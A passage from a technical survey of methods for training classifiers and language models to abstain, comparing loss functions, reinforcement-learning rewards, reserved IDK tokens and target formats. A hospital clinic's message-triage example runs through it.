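| Rehearsal (replaying earlier kinds of example) | 67.0 | 1.4 | 69.3 | 11.8 | 29.2% |
| R-Tuning-style data | 68.3 | 8.9 | 80.4 | 53.8 | 27.1% |
| Resetting neurons | 71.9 | 35.8 | 82.9 | 62.0 | 30.3% |

Resetting neurons gave the best results here with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, which supports the view that much of the ability remained after fine-tuning. On FalseQA, however, F1 rose from 56.5 to 68.3 while the gap fell from 23.3 to 17.6, so the repaired model refused more without getting better at choosing what to refuse.

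Rehearsal's results show how misleading F1 can be. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question gets an F1 of 66.7. Rehearsal scored 67.0 on non-existent concepts with a gap of 1.4, so it refused answerable and unanswerable questions at almost the same rate. A test with only unanswerable questions, like Shen's set of 187, can't detect this.

The unrepaired model still had a 50-point gap on KUQ, so HotpotQA did far less damage than PISTOL did in Shen's experiments. Kang's account suggests this may be because HotpotQA's questions are about real facts, some of which the model already knew, whereas every PISTOL row trained the model in Shen's experiments to answer a question about something unfamiliar. But the two studies used different models and tests, and neither checked this explanation.

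### Abstention signals in ordinary chat models

A model can have this problem without any extra fine-tuning. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each reply, they took the highest score of any token that could begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention. The sign of this margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

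The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models contained useful information about which questions to decline but often didn't use it.

Nguyen's team then looked for the components of each model that drive this decision, and found that they typically made up about 5% of those examined. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Moderately amplifying the abstaining components cut wrongful answers by about a third, but it also raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 41.5% of answerable questions.

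A small classifier that read the activity of the whole group did better, improving the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 percentage points and reducing wrongful abstentions to 12.7%. This supports Shi's distinction between having the information and acting on it. But Nguyen's team didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning causes the difference.

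Abstaining on an ambiguous question may also depend on different activations from abstaining on an unfamiliar one. For *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differ in one detail. For example, "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous, but has a clear answer if it specifies the 2006 film. They averaged the difference in activations over 64 such pairs to get a direction for ambiguity, and did the same for missing knowledge and harmful requests.

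Adding one of these directions to Qwen3-4B's activations could make the model abstain more, and subtracting it could make the model abstain less. The directions overlapped only slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The activations for ambiguous and clear questions were harder to separate than those for fictional and real names.

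SEAT's name-change term and its tests both concern things the model has never encountered. Such cases overlap little with ambiguous questions, so a model that still declines questions about invented contracts might no longer ask which film a user means.

The small overlap can still have unwanted effects. Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests from a model's activations while asking it who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model hadn't recognised the name before the change, but afterwards it named an actress who doesn't exist. Fine-tuning a model to refuse fewer harmless requests might therefore also make it invent more answers, though this experiment involved no fine-tuning.

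Itai and colleagues also describe earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model declines to answer by default and that recognising a name switches this off. Perhaps fine-tuning on invented company names teaches a model to treat any similar name as one it recognises. This would explain why SEAT's altered names help, but none of these studies tested this explanation.

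### How far the results apply to deployed systems

Shen and colleagues describe the loss of abstention as a threat to trustworthy deployment, and Shi and colleagues cite problems in law, medicine and education. Both teams' fine-tuning experiments, like Kang's, used question-answering datasets and open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Nguyen's team repeated part of its analysis on open models with 27 and 35 billion parameters but didn't fine-tune them.

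The experiments most closely resemble what happens when a business fine-tunes a small open model on its own facts, as the clinic would with its doctors' hours. They are weaker evidence about a large commercial assistant, whose developer can mix in many other kinds of training data and test for abstention before release. Fine-tuning on broader chat data can have the opposite effect, as it generally did for the Llama 3.1 model in *AbstentionBench*.

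## Can a penalty for wrong answers replace abstention targets?

Cross-entropy lowers the score of "abstain" on every valid row. A loss with a fixed penalty for abstaining can raise that score instead, even on a message whose target is "urgent". The clinic would only have to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with taking up a nurse's time, without labeling any message "abstain".

A penalty for wrong answers is the main exception to the claim that valid rows can't teach a model to abstain. It works only if the model makes mistakes on those rows, so it depends heavily on which rows the clinic has kept.

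### A fixed price for abstaining

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, train two functions together. The classifier *h* picks a label, and the rejection function *r* decides whether to give it. With the two labels written as +1 and −1, the cost of one row is

$$L(h, r, x, y) = \mathbb{1}[y\,h(x) \le 0]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x) > 0] + c\;\mathbb{1}[r(x) \le 0]$$

The penalties are the same as in Chow's rule, with *c* as the penalty for abstaining, but here they affect training. Cortes and colleagues learn *r* separately because a threshold on confidence is generally not the best rule when the classifier is imperfect.

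This cost jumps between 0, *c* and 1, so gradient descent can't use it directly. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Boosting with Abstention*, replace it with convex upper bounds, which are easier to minimise. A simpler replacement is to average the cost over the model's own probabilities. For a message with the target "urgent", that gives

$$\ell = p_{\text{routine}} + c\,p_{\text{abstain}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{\text{abstain}}} = p_{\text{abstain}}\,(c - \ell)$$

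Gradient descent raises the score of "abstain" whenever the average cost is above *c*, the cost of abstaining. Suppose *c* is 0.2, a wrong answer costs 1 and a correct one costs 0. If the correct answer is "urgent" and the model gives probability 0.6 to "urgent", 0.3 to "routine" and 0.1 to "abstain", the average cost is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.32. This is above 0.2, so the score of "abstain" goes up.

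Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, keep the logarithm from cross-entropy and treat each prediction as a bet on a horse race. The gambler can hold some money back, and the "abstain" output is the share held back:

$$\ell = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{o}\right)$$

The payoff on a winning bet is *o*. If *o* is higher than the number of labels, the best strategy is never to abstain, and if it is below 1, the best strategy is always to abstain. For the clinic's two labels, *o* must therefore lie between 1 and 2. Within that range, the model should bet on a label only if its probability is above 1/*o*, so a payoff of 1.25 matches the clinic's threshold of 0.8.

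The table shows the gradient for "abstain" on the same "urgent" message, early in training and after the model has mostly learned it. Gradient descent raises the score when the gradient is negative.

| Loss | Probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Probabilities 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| Fixed price, *c* = 0.2 | −0.012 | +0.013 |
| Deep Gamblers, *o* = 1.25 | −0.018 | +0.014 |

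With both of the new losses, a row labelled "urgent" pushes the model towards abstaining as well as towards "urgent" until "urgent" has 80% of the probability assigned to the two definite labels. Above that share, the row pushes the model away from abstaining.

This causes trouble at the start of training, when a classifier is unsure about every row. On a ten-category photo dataset, Liu and colleagues found that networks with a payoff below 6.3 learned only to abstain. They avoided this by training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs. Having more than two labels also complicates Cortes and colleagues' approach. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* cites an argument that minimising the multi-label version doesn't reliably lead to the best abstention rule, and that cross-entropy with a confidence threshold can work better in practice.

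### A quota instead of a price

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, let the developer choose the coverage, which is the share of inputs that the model answers. Their network has an extra output *g*, between 0 and 1, for whether to answer. The main part of the loss is

$$\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; q - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g(x_i)\right)^2$$

where *q* is the target coverage and *λ* sets the penalty for falling short of it. The first term is the masked loss again, with *g* in place of the switch *m*. When dataset builders drop a row, the trained model has no record of why. SelectiveNet learns the switch from the inputs, so it can apply the same choice to a new message.

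Let *R* be the current value of the first term. Its slope with respect to one row's *g* is that row's loss minus *R*, divided by the sum of all the *g*s. The network can therefore reduce the first term by lowering *g* on any row with an above-average loss, as far as the quota allows. On its own, this objective would lead the network to start ignoring rows before it had learned useful features from them, so Geifman and El-Yaniv add another output that is trained on every row in the ordinary way and counts for half of the total loss.

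An abstention target suits the clinic poorly if the clinic has already dropped the disputed messages. With a target coverage of 80%, SelectiveNet could learn to abstain on 160 of the 800 remaining messages, even though all three annotators agreed on them.

Both teams tested their methods on the photos in ten categories. The table gives the selective risk, the percentage of errors among the photos the network answered.

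| Coverage | Ordinary network with a threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Most of the improvement comes from abstaining on the least certain photos, which an ordinary network with a threshold can also do. The special losses add a little more. The Deep Gamblers network also made fewer errors at full coverage, so the comparison overstates how well it chooses when to abstain. Every test photo belonged to one of the ten categories, so these results apply to difficult inputs, not out-of-scope ones.

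### What a penalty can find in the clinic's data

Suppose the clinic keeps all three votes on each of its 920 in-scope messages and treats every vote as a separate row. A split message then has two rows with one label and one row with the other. Any answer is wrong on at least one of the three rows, so the average penalty for answering is at least 1/3 per vote, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. The best policy is therefore to abstain on the 120 split messages, and the loss leads the model towards doing so without any abstention targets.

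If the clinic drops those messages and a classifier labels the other 800 correctly, abstaining on any of the 800 would add 0.2 to the loss without preventing a mistake.

The same thing happens with new messages that 70% of annotators would call urgent, like the one about red stitches. What the model learns about them depends on how the clinic turned votes on similar messages into labels.

| Labels in the training data | Share labelled "urgent" | Average cost of answering "urgent" | Cheaper choice when abstaining costs 0.2 |
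|---|---|---|---|
| Every individual vote | 70.0% | 0.300 | Abstain |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 0.216 | Abstain, narrowly |
| Majority of five | 83.7% | 0.163 | Answer |
| Unanimous among three, the rest dropped | 92.7% | 0.073 | Answer |

Keeping individual votes also protects against memorisation. If each message has only one label, a large network can fit almost any set of labels, leaving no training errors for the penalty to act on. The network can't fit two different labels for the same message, so some errors remain where votes conflict.

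The model also has to connect disagreement with something in the text, such as "a bit red", to abstain on new messages. *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (Thulasidasan et al., 2019) reports that this can work for images. Its abstaining classifier learned to represent particular input features that went with unreliable labels.

### Rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a language model's own replies. As in the TriviaQA experiment by Kang and colleagues, the model should learn to abstain when the reward for abstaining is higher than the average reward for guessing.

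In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for "I don't know". If the model has probability *p* of being right, the average reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, so answering is better than abstaining when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. They trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option that was never the correct answer.

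| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B: right, wrong, abstained (%) | Qwen 4B: right, wrong, abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1, 50.8, 0 | 60.6, 39.3, 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4, 46.4, 7.0 | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0, 6.0, 78.0 | 55.7, 27.0, 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0, 0, 100 | 48.0, 10.3, 41.0 |

In the top row, neither model abstained, as the arithmetic predicts. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so at a break-even of 0.25 abstaining never beats guessing. The bottom row shows how much the right setting depends on the model. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer, which would earn about −0.06 per question, far less than the 0.3 for always abstaining. Qwen got 67.5% right, which would earn 0.35, slightly more than always abstaining. The test had only about 100 questions,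 so small differences in the table mean little.

The penalty did not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended maths problems. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Before this training it had said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, even though the prompt offered that option, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. In another run, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned the model with "I don't know" as the target on a random 30% of rows before reinforcement learning. It then abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, right answers fell by 31 points and wrong answers by 8, though this run also used a different reward for abstaining (−0.5).

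In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had much better results with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on real user requests and compared each reply with web pages. A reply earned 0 if a second language model found that it contradicted the pages, and 1 otherwise. They then tested the model on short factual questions (PopQA) and difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), with an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

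| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy on the questions it attempted | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA and 27.5% of GPQA. These figures imply that right answers on PopQA fell by only about 2 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by 44. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model hadn't forgotten facts. It still answered far too often, since about 60% of its answers on PopQA were wrong.

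It is surprising that this reward didn't make the model abstain on everything, because "I don't know" earns the same 1 as a right answer. Chen's team also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, using the KL divergence with a weight *β*. The best possible policy under such a penalty is a standard result:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

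With *β* at 0.001, wrong answers practically disappear, while right answers and abstentions keep their original ratio. Suppose the original model was right 60% of the time on one question, wrong 35% and abstained 5%. The ideal policy would be right 92% of the time and abstain 8%. On a question where the original model was right 1% of the time, wrong 94% and abstained 5%, the ideal policy would abstain 83% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and the model gets no reward to learn from on a new question. But the formula explains how an equal reward for right answers and abstentions can produce selective abstention, and why the original model must already abstain occasionally. Chen and colleagues say the training builds on the model's existing ability to express uncertainty.

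A reward can also depend on whether a model's answers agree with each other. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, sampled ten replies to each question, each containing an answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". A program grouped answers with the same meaning. A reply earned a point for "sure" if its group had at least five members, or for "unsure" if it had fewer. A separate reward for correct answers discouraged the model from consistently giving the same wrong answer.

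They trained only on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and compared the result with R-Tuning. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B and measure how well the trained model both answers the questions that the original model got right and abstains on those it got wrong. A perfect score is 100.

| Method | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Science exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
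| Reinforcement learning with one uncertainty score per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| An and Xu's reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning did better on the kind of question it was trained on and much worse on the others. The middle row suggests that much of the difference comes from using reinforcement learning at all. An and Xu count "unsure" replies as abstentions even though they still contain an answer, so a deployed system would need a program to withhold that answer. This reward might also be useful for ambiguity, since a question with two readings could split the ten answers into small groups, but the tests covered only factual knowledge.

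### Training on solvable problems

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain on problems it can't solve, but no direct reason to notice that a problem has no solution. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) show how large that gap can be in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, rewarding a correct answer with 1 and anything else with 0. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

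Training on these solvable problems made all four models worse at declining unanswerable ones. On UMWP, a set of maths word problems with missing or faulty information, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The language model o3-mini wrote these versions by making changes such as deleting a key fact or making one vague. The table gives refusal rates on UMWP and on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions.

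| Model | UMWP, solvable only | UMWP, 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, solvable only | SelfAware, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model needed 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. For the other models, 1% had little effect. At 10%, accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, but it fell by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. At 50%, Llama's average accuracy fell from 36% to 25%.

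The SelfAware results are probably weaker than they look. All the answerable tests were in maths, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware without losing points on the other tests. The UMWP results are more convincing because the models still solved similar problems that had answers.

This experiment doesn't test a penalty. On solvable problems, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earned 0, so the reward favoured guessing. A penalty would have encouraged the models to abstain on difficult problems, but it might not have helped with the unanswerable ones. One problem, about erasing a number from a list, had been changed to omit where the list started. A model trained only on solvable problems treated the list as having 18 numbers and got 37. A neat whole number is usually a good sign on solvable problems, so the answer would have given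 the model little indication of a mistake. The closest test of a penalty on solvable maths is Granite's, which produced no abstentions.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, also relied on unanswerable rows, which made up about 60% of their training data. They had found that reasoning models often notice missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carry on. Their reward is

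$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where *acc* is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, *n* is the number of sentences of reasoning and *k* is the first one that identifies the missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and finally abstains earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 10 and abstains, it earns 1.

In the paper's results, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points across four models (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. But rewarding accuracy alone also improved abstention, with a similar loss of accuracy. Much of the gain may therefore come from the labels that mark which questions are unanswerable, while the efficiency term mainly shortened the reasoning.

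### Which inputs does a penalty cover?

A penalty for wrong answers can be enough on its own to teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions. The training examples have correct answers, so the model's mistakes show where it is guessing, and nobody has to identify those questions in advance. This works only if the model still says "I don't know" often enough for the reward to strengthen it and still gets some of the training questions wrong. The experiments with Qwen models met both conditions, but in Granite's maths run the model said "I don't know" too rarely.

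A penalty for wrong answers can teach the clinic's model to send ambiguous messages to a nurse if the dataset still includes the rows that annotators disagreed on, preferably with every vote. If those rows were filtered out, the penalty teaches the model to answer most ambiguous messages. None of the language-model experiments tested this directly. A reward that counts only "I don't know" as abstaining also gives no credit for asking a patient what she meant.

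Penalising wrong answers on valid rows isn't enough for out-of-scope inputs, because those rows contain no out-of-scope mistakes to penalise. Liu and colleagues did find some generalisation in a small experiment. A network trained on two overlapping clusters of points, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also rejected a new cluster at (5, −5). But the new cluster is equally far from the other two, so it lies on an extension of the border where the network had already learned to abstain. They didn't test a cluster at (5, 5), where the network would probably have answered confidently.

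The clinic could add its 80 out-of-scope messages to the training data and count both "urgent" and "routine" as wrong. Either answer to "Why did you bill me twice?" would then receive a penalty of 1, while abstaining would receive 0.2. Because abstaining has the lowest penalty, the message works as an abstention target even though nobody has labelled it "abstain". The unanswerable maths problems worked the same way.

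## What should the target be when no answer is valid?

If the clinic keeps its disputed and out-of-scope messages, it needs a target for each of them. A single "abstain" label is the most obvious of several options, which teach a model different things. Some of these options give the model no way to show why it is abstaining.

### Both labels or neither

Suppose ten people read the message "I've felt dizzy since this morning", and five call it urgent and five routine. If the clinic uses the vote shares as the target, each label gets 0.5. When no label fits, as with "Why did you bill me twice?", a common choice is a flat target, which gives every label the same probability. With two labels, that is also 0.5 each.

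Training therefore pushes the model towards the same output on both messages. A model that fits both targets perfectly has a loss of 0.693 on each, and no threshold or temperature can separate the two messages. This might not matter during the day, because both fall below the clinic's threshold of 0.8 and go to the nurse. But if no nurse is available at night, the safe response to a 50% chance of an emergency is to wake the doctor on call, and that rule would also wake the doctor for a message about a bill.

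Both labels could apply to the dizzy patient, and neither applies to the bill. The classifier needs different outputs for these two situations.

| Form of target | Outputs | "I've felt dizzy since this morning" | "Why did you bill me twice?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the first, flat for the second | urgent, routine | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| One "abstain" label | urgent, routine, abstain | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
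| Votes plus a "neither" label | urgent, routine, neither | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A separate yes-or-no output for each label | urgent, routine | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A single "abstain" label sends both messages to a person but doesn't separate them. Votes plus a "neither" label would probably suit the clinic best. The nurse would get the dizzy patient's message because both definite labels fall below 0.8, and the billing desk would get the other message.

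A separate yes-or-no output for each label also works, because the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Networks that read chest X-rays use such outputs, since one X-ray can show several problems. But a target of 1 for both labels doesn't record whether the annotators split five to five or nine to one, so the clinic couldn't apply its threshold in the same way.

Researchers have also tried intermediate targets for CheXpert's "uncertain" labels, with modest results. Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, used random values between 0.55 and 0.85 and reached an average AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.863 for masking. Barbano, Tartaglione and colleagues (2021), in *A Two-Step Explainable Approach for COVID-19 Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, used 0.5 and scored slightly lower on average than Irvin's original masked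 network.

### What votes leave out

A vote distribution preserves disagreement that a majority label discards, and Pavlovic's experiments on digit images suggest that its main benefit is better calibration on difficult inputs. However, estimating one well takes many annotators. With three votes, the share for "urgent" can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

Votes also record only the answer each person picked, and that person may accept others. Liu and colleagues had linguistics students label 1,645 sentence pairs, marking every label that fits some reasonable reading. In the first sentence of one pair, it is March and a couple plan to marry "next December". In the second, the wedding is next year. The first entails the second if "next December" means December of next year, and contradicts it if it means the coming December.

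Of nine crowdworkers who had to choose one label for a sentence pair, three chose entailment, four contradiction and two neutral. All nine agreed once the sentence specified which December. A target based on vote shares would give 22% to neutral, which is wrong on both readings. For another pair, only one worker in nine chose a label that was correct on one of the two readings, so that label would get 11%.

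People can often see the other readings if someone asks about them. When Liu's team showed workers reworded versions of each ambiguous sentence, an average of 93.7% accepted every real interpretation. The clinic could let annotators tick every label they could defend, or none. Ticking both labels would mark a message as disputed, and ticking neither would mark it as out of scope. Annotators might tick too many labels, since the workers also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, though these were close paraphrases and some may have been fair readings.

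Label sets are harder to learn than single labels. Liu's team adapted classifiers to predict them, and the best one got the exact set right for only 43.6% of the pairs.

### An extra class or a flat target

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, compared an extra class with a flat target. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and used handwritten letters as outliers, meaning out-of-scope training rows. In one version, the letters had their own "background" class. In another, the network had only the ten digit outputs, and the loss on a letter was

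$$\ell = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{C}$$

where *C* is the number of labels. With ten digits, gradient descent lowers the score of any digit above 0.1 and raises the score of any digit below it. Dhamija and his co-authors call this the Entropic Open-Set loss, because a flat distribution has the highest possible entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

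They then tested the network on characters from Devanagari, a script it had never seen. They set the threshold so that the network accepted only 1% of these characters, and measured the share of digits it still accepted and labelled correctly. They repeated the test with a larger network that sorts photos into ten categories, using photos from other categories as outliers.

| Training method | Digits, tested against Devanagari | Photos, tested against other unseen categories | Photos, tested against house numbers |
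|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 7.8% | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Extra class | 75.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Flat target | 95.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Flat target and feature-length penalty | 96.6% | 36.0% | 50.7% |

On digits, the flat target was far better than an extra class, and on unseen photo categories the two were about equal. Against house numbers, the flat target was worse than training without outliers. The choice of training outliers also mattered. Photos look nothing like digits, so training on them didn't help the digit network reject letters, although training on letters did help it reject photos.

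Dhamija and his co-authors object that the extra class requires the network to gather all outliers into one region of its features, however little they have in common. A flat target lets an outlier share some features with the digits as long as the network responds weakly. They measured this response as the length of the feature vector, the list of numbers from which the network computes its scores. With the flat target, the average length fell from 32.3 to 1.5 for Devanagari characters and from 94.9 to 50.1 for digits.

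Their second loss, called Objectosphere, trains this difference directly. It penalises any feature length above zero for outliers and any below a chosen minimum for valid images. Multiplying the network's probabilities by the feature length improved the photo results further, to 43.3% against unseen categories and 54.5% against house numbers.

Feature length might also distinguish inputs that fit both labels from inputs that fit neither. The clinic could train its model to give both the dizzy patient's message and the billing question probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but with long features for the message and short features for the question. Dhamija's experiments had no disputed rows, so this is untested.

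### A reserved token

A language model can have an equivalent of the extra class. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an IDK token to the vocabularies of several models and gave it part of the target whenever a model's most likely next token was wrong. The IDK token's share of the target was

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\max}}\right)$$

and the correct token kept the rest. Suppose a model continues "Paris is the capital of" with a probability of 0.6 for "Germany" and 0.3 for "France". The ratio is 0.5, so the target is 0.75 for "France" and 0.25 for IDK. If "France" had almost no probability, the split would be close to half and half.

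The factor of one half stops IDK from becoming a better prediction than the correct token. When the model's top prediction is correct, *λ* is zero and an extra term penalises any probability on IDK. Without these two safeguards, the model learned to predict IDK almost everywhere.

The team trained on a billion tokens of ordinary text, so nobody had to label any rows. This training was further pretraining rather than supervised fine-tuning. The team then tested Mistral 7B on factual questions reworded as sentences to complete. The shares below follow from the published precision and recall.

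| | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after | PopQA before | PopQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 20.5% |
| Wrong | 48.0% | 19.7% | 64.5% | 5.7% |
| Abstained | 0% | 28.3% | 0% | 73.8% |

On TriviaQA, the model made far fewer mistakes without losing any correct answers overall, which is an excellent result. On PopQA, it lost more than two fifths of its correct answers, so the paper understates the loss by calling it small. A method that needs no training came close on both tests. It samples several answers from the original model and abstains unless more than half agree, which left 24% wrong on TriviaQA and 9% on PopQA.

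The method also failed on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability for IDK was so low that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous and disrupted training.

A more basic problem is that a wrong prediction in ordinary text doesn't always mean missing knowledge. If a story continues "The patient felt" with "tired" and the model predicted "better", part of the target probability moves to the IDK token even though both words are reasonable. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the method only to factual tokens such as names. When they tested the model on summarization, they ignored the IDK token.

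A single IDK token also doesn't show whether a message is unclear or out of scope. The clinic could reserve one token for each case and start each abstaining reply with the right one. A program could then route the message without interpreting the rest of the reply.

### Refusals in words

Most fine-tuning data uses ordinary sentences as abstention targets. For the clinic's chat model, the targets could look like this:

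| Form of target | "I've felt dizzy since this morning" | "Why did you bill me twice?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | "I don't know." | "I don't know." |
| Stated confidence | "Urgent, about 50% sure." | None that makes sense |
| Question or reason | "I can't tell yet whether this is urgent. Have you fainted, or do you have any chest pain?" | "This is about a bill, so I can't sort it as urgent or routine. The billing desk can help." |

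A fixed sentence is easy for a program to recognise, and every abstention row trains the same tokens. But it gives the patient no guidance on what to do next.

Varied wording sounds more natural but can make a model abstain less often than its probabilities suggest. Suppose a model gives "Urgent" a probability of 0.3 as the first word and divides the other 0.7 equally among seven ways to begin an abstention. Each of those has only 0.1. A program that always picks the most likely token will therefore answer "Urgent", even though the model gave abstaining 70%. The clinic can avoid this by starting every abstention with the same few words and varying the rest. (SEAT's KL term avoids the choice of wording by using the original model's own reply as the target.)

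Stated confidence suits unfamiliar questions, where the developer can set the number by sampling the model's answers and counting how many are right. It also suits disputed messages, where the number can come from the votes. The reply still contains an answer, so a program has to withhold it if the number is too low. Cross-entropy is a crude way to train the number. If the target is 90%, the loss doesn't penalize 80% less than 10%, because both are just different tokens from the target. For the billing question, no percentage would be correct, since neither label applies.

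Replies that give a reason take more work to write, but a model can draft them. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, started with 20 hand-written pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question asks which animal is on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, which has a fruit-like design there instead. The language model used these pairs as examples to rewrite thousands of answerable questions into ones that were incomplete, ambiguous, based on a false premise or about the future. The team then told the model what was wrong with each new question, had it write a reply explaining the problem, and fine-tuned it on the replies that passed a quality check.

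Training raised the average human rating of helpfulness for Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.71 to 1.24. Ratings on ambiguous questions rose less, from 0.03 to 0.40, while the trained model scored 1.95 on questions about the future. It also often misidentified why a question was unanswerable. Its average F1 for sorting unanswerable questions into the four types was 0.436 on one test set, up from 0.076.

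The trained model was also better at detecting unanswerable questions than one trained with R-Tuning, which uses fixed phrases such as "I am unsure". But the two methods used different training rows, so we can't tell whether the wording caused the improvement.

### Abstain-R1

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) combined a fixed refusal with a specific explanation, then rewarded the model for getting the explanation right. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on about 4,600 examples from 12 of the datasets in *AbstentionBench*. The examples covered areas including maths, medicine and reading comprehension, and about half were unanswerable questions.

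A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the targets. For an unanswerable question, the target had to begin with an abstention, followed by either a useful question or a statement of what information was missing. For example, one problem in the paper is to find the value of *x*² + *y*, but *y* is never defined. A good clarification points out that *y* is missing instead of requesting information that isn't needed.

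The team excluded questions whose meaning is unclear, which would include one that depends on which December someone means. The message about dizziness would have been kept, because its meaning is clear and only some facts are missing.

In the second stage, the team used reinforcement learning on maths problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, about 30% of them unanswerable. The model wrote five replies to each problem, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. Apart from one point for using the required format, the rewards were as follows:

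| Reply | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong or missing clarification | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with a correct clarification | −1 | 1 |

A separate 3-billion-parameter model judged each clarification by comparing it with a reference.

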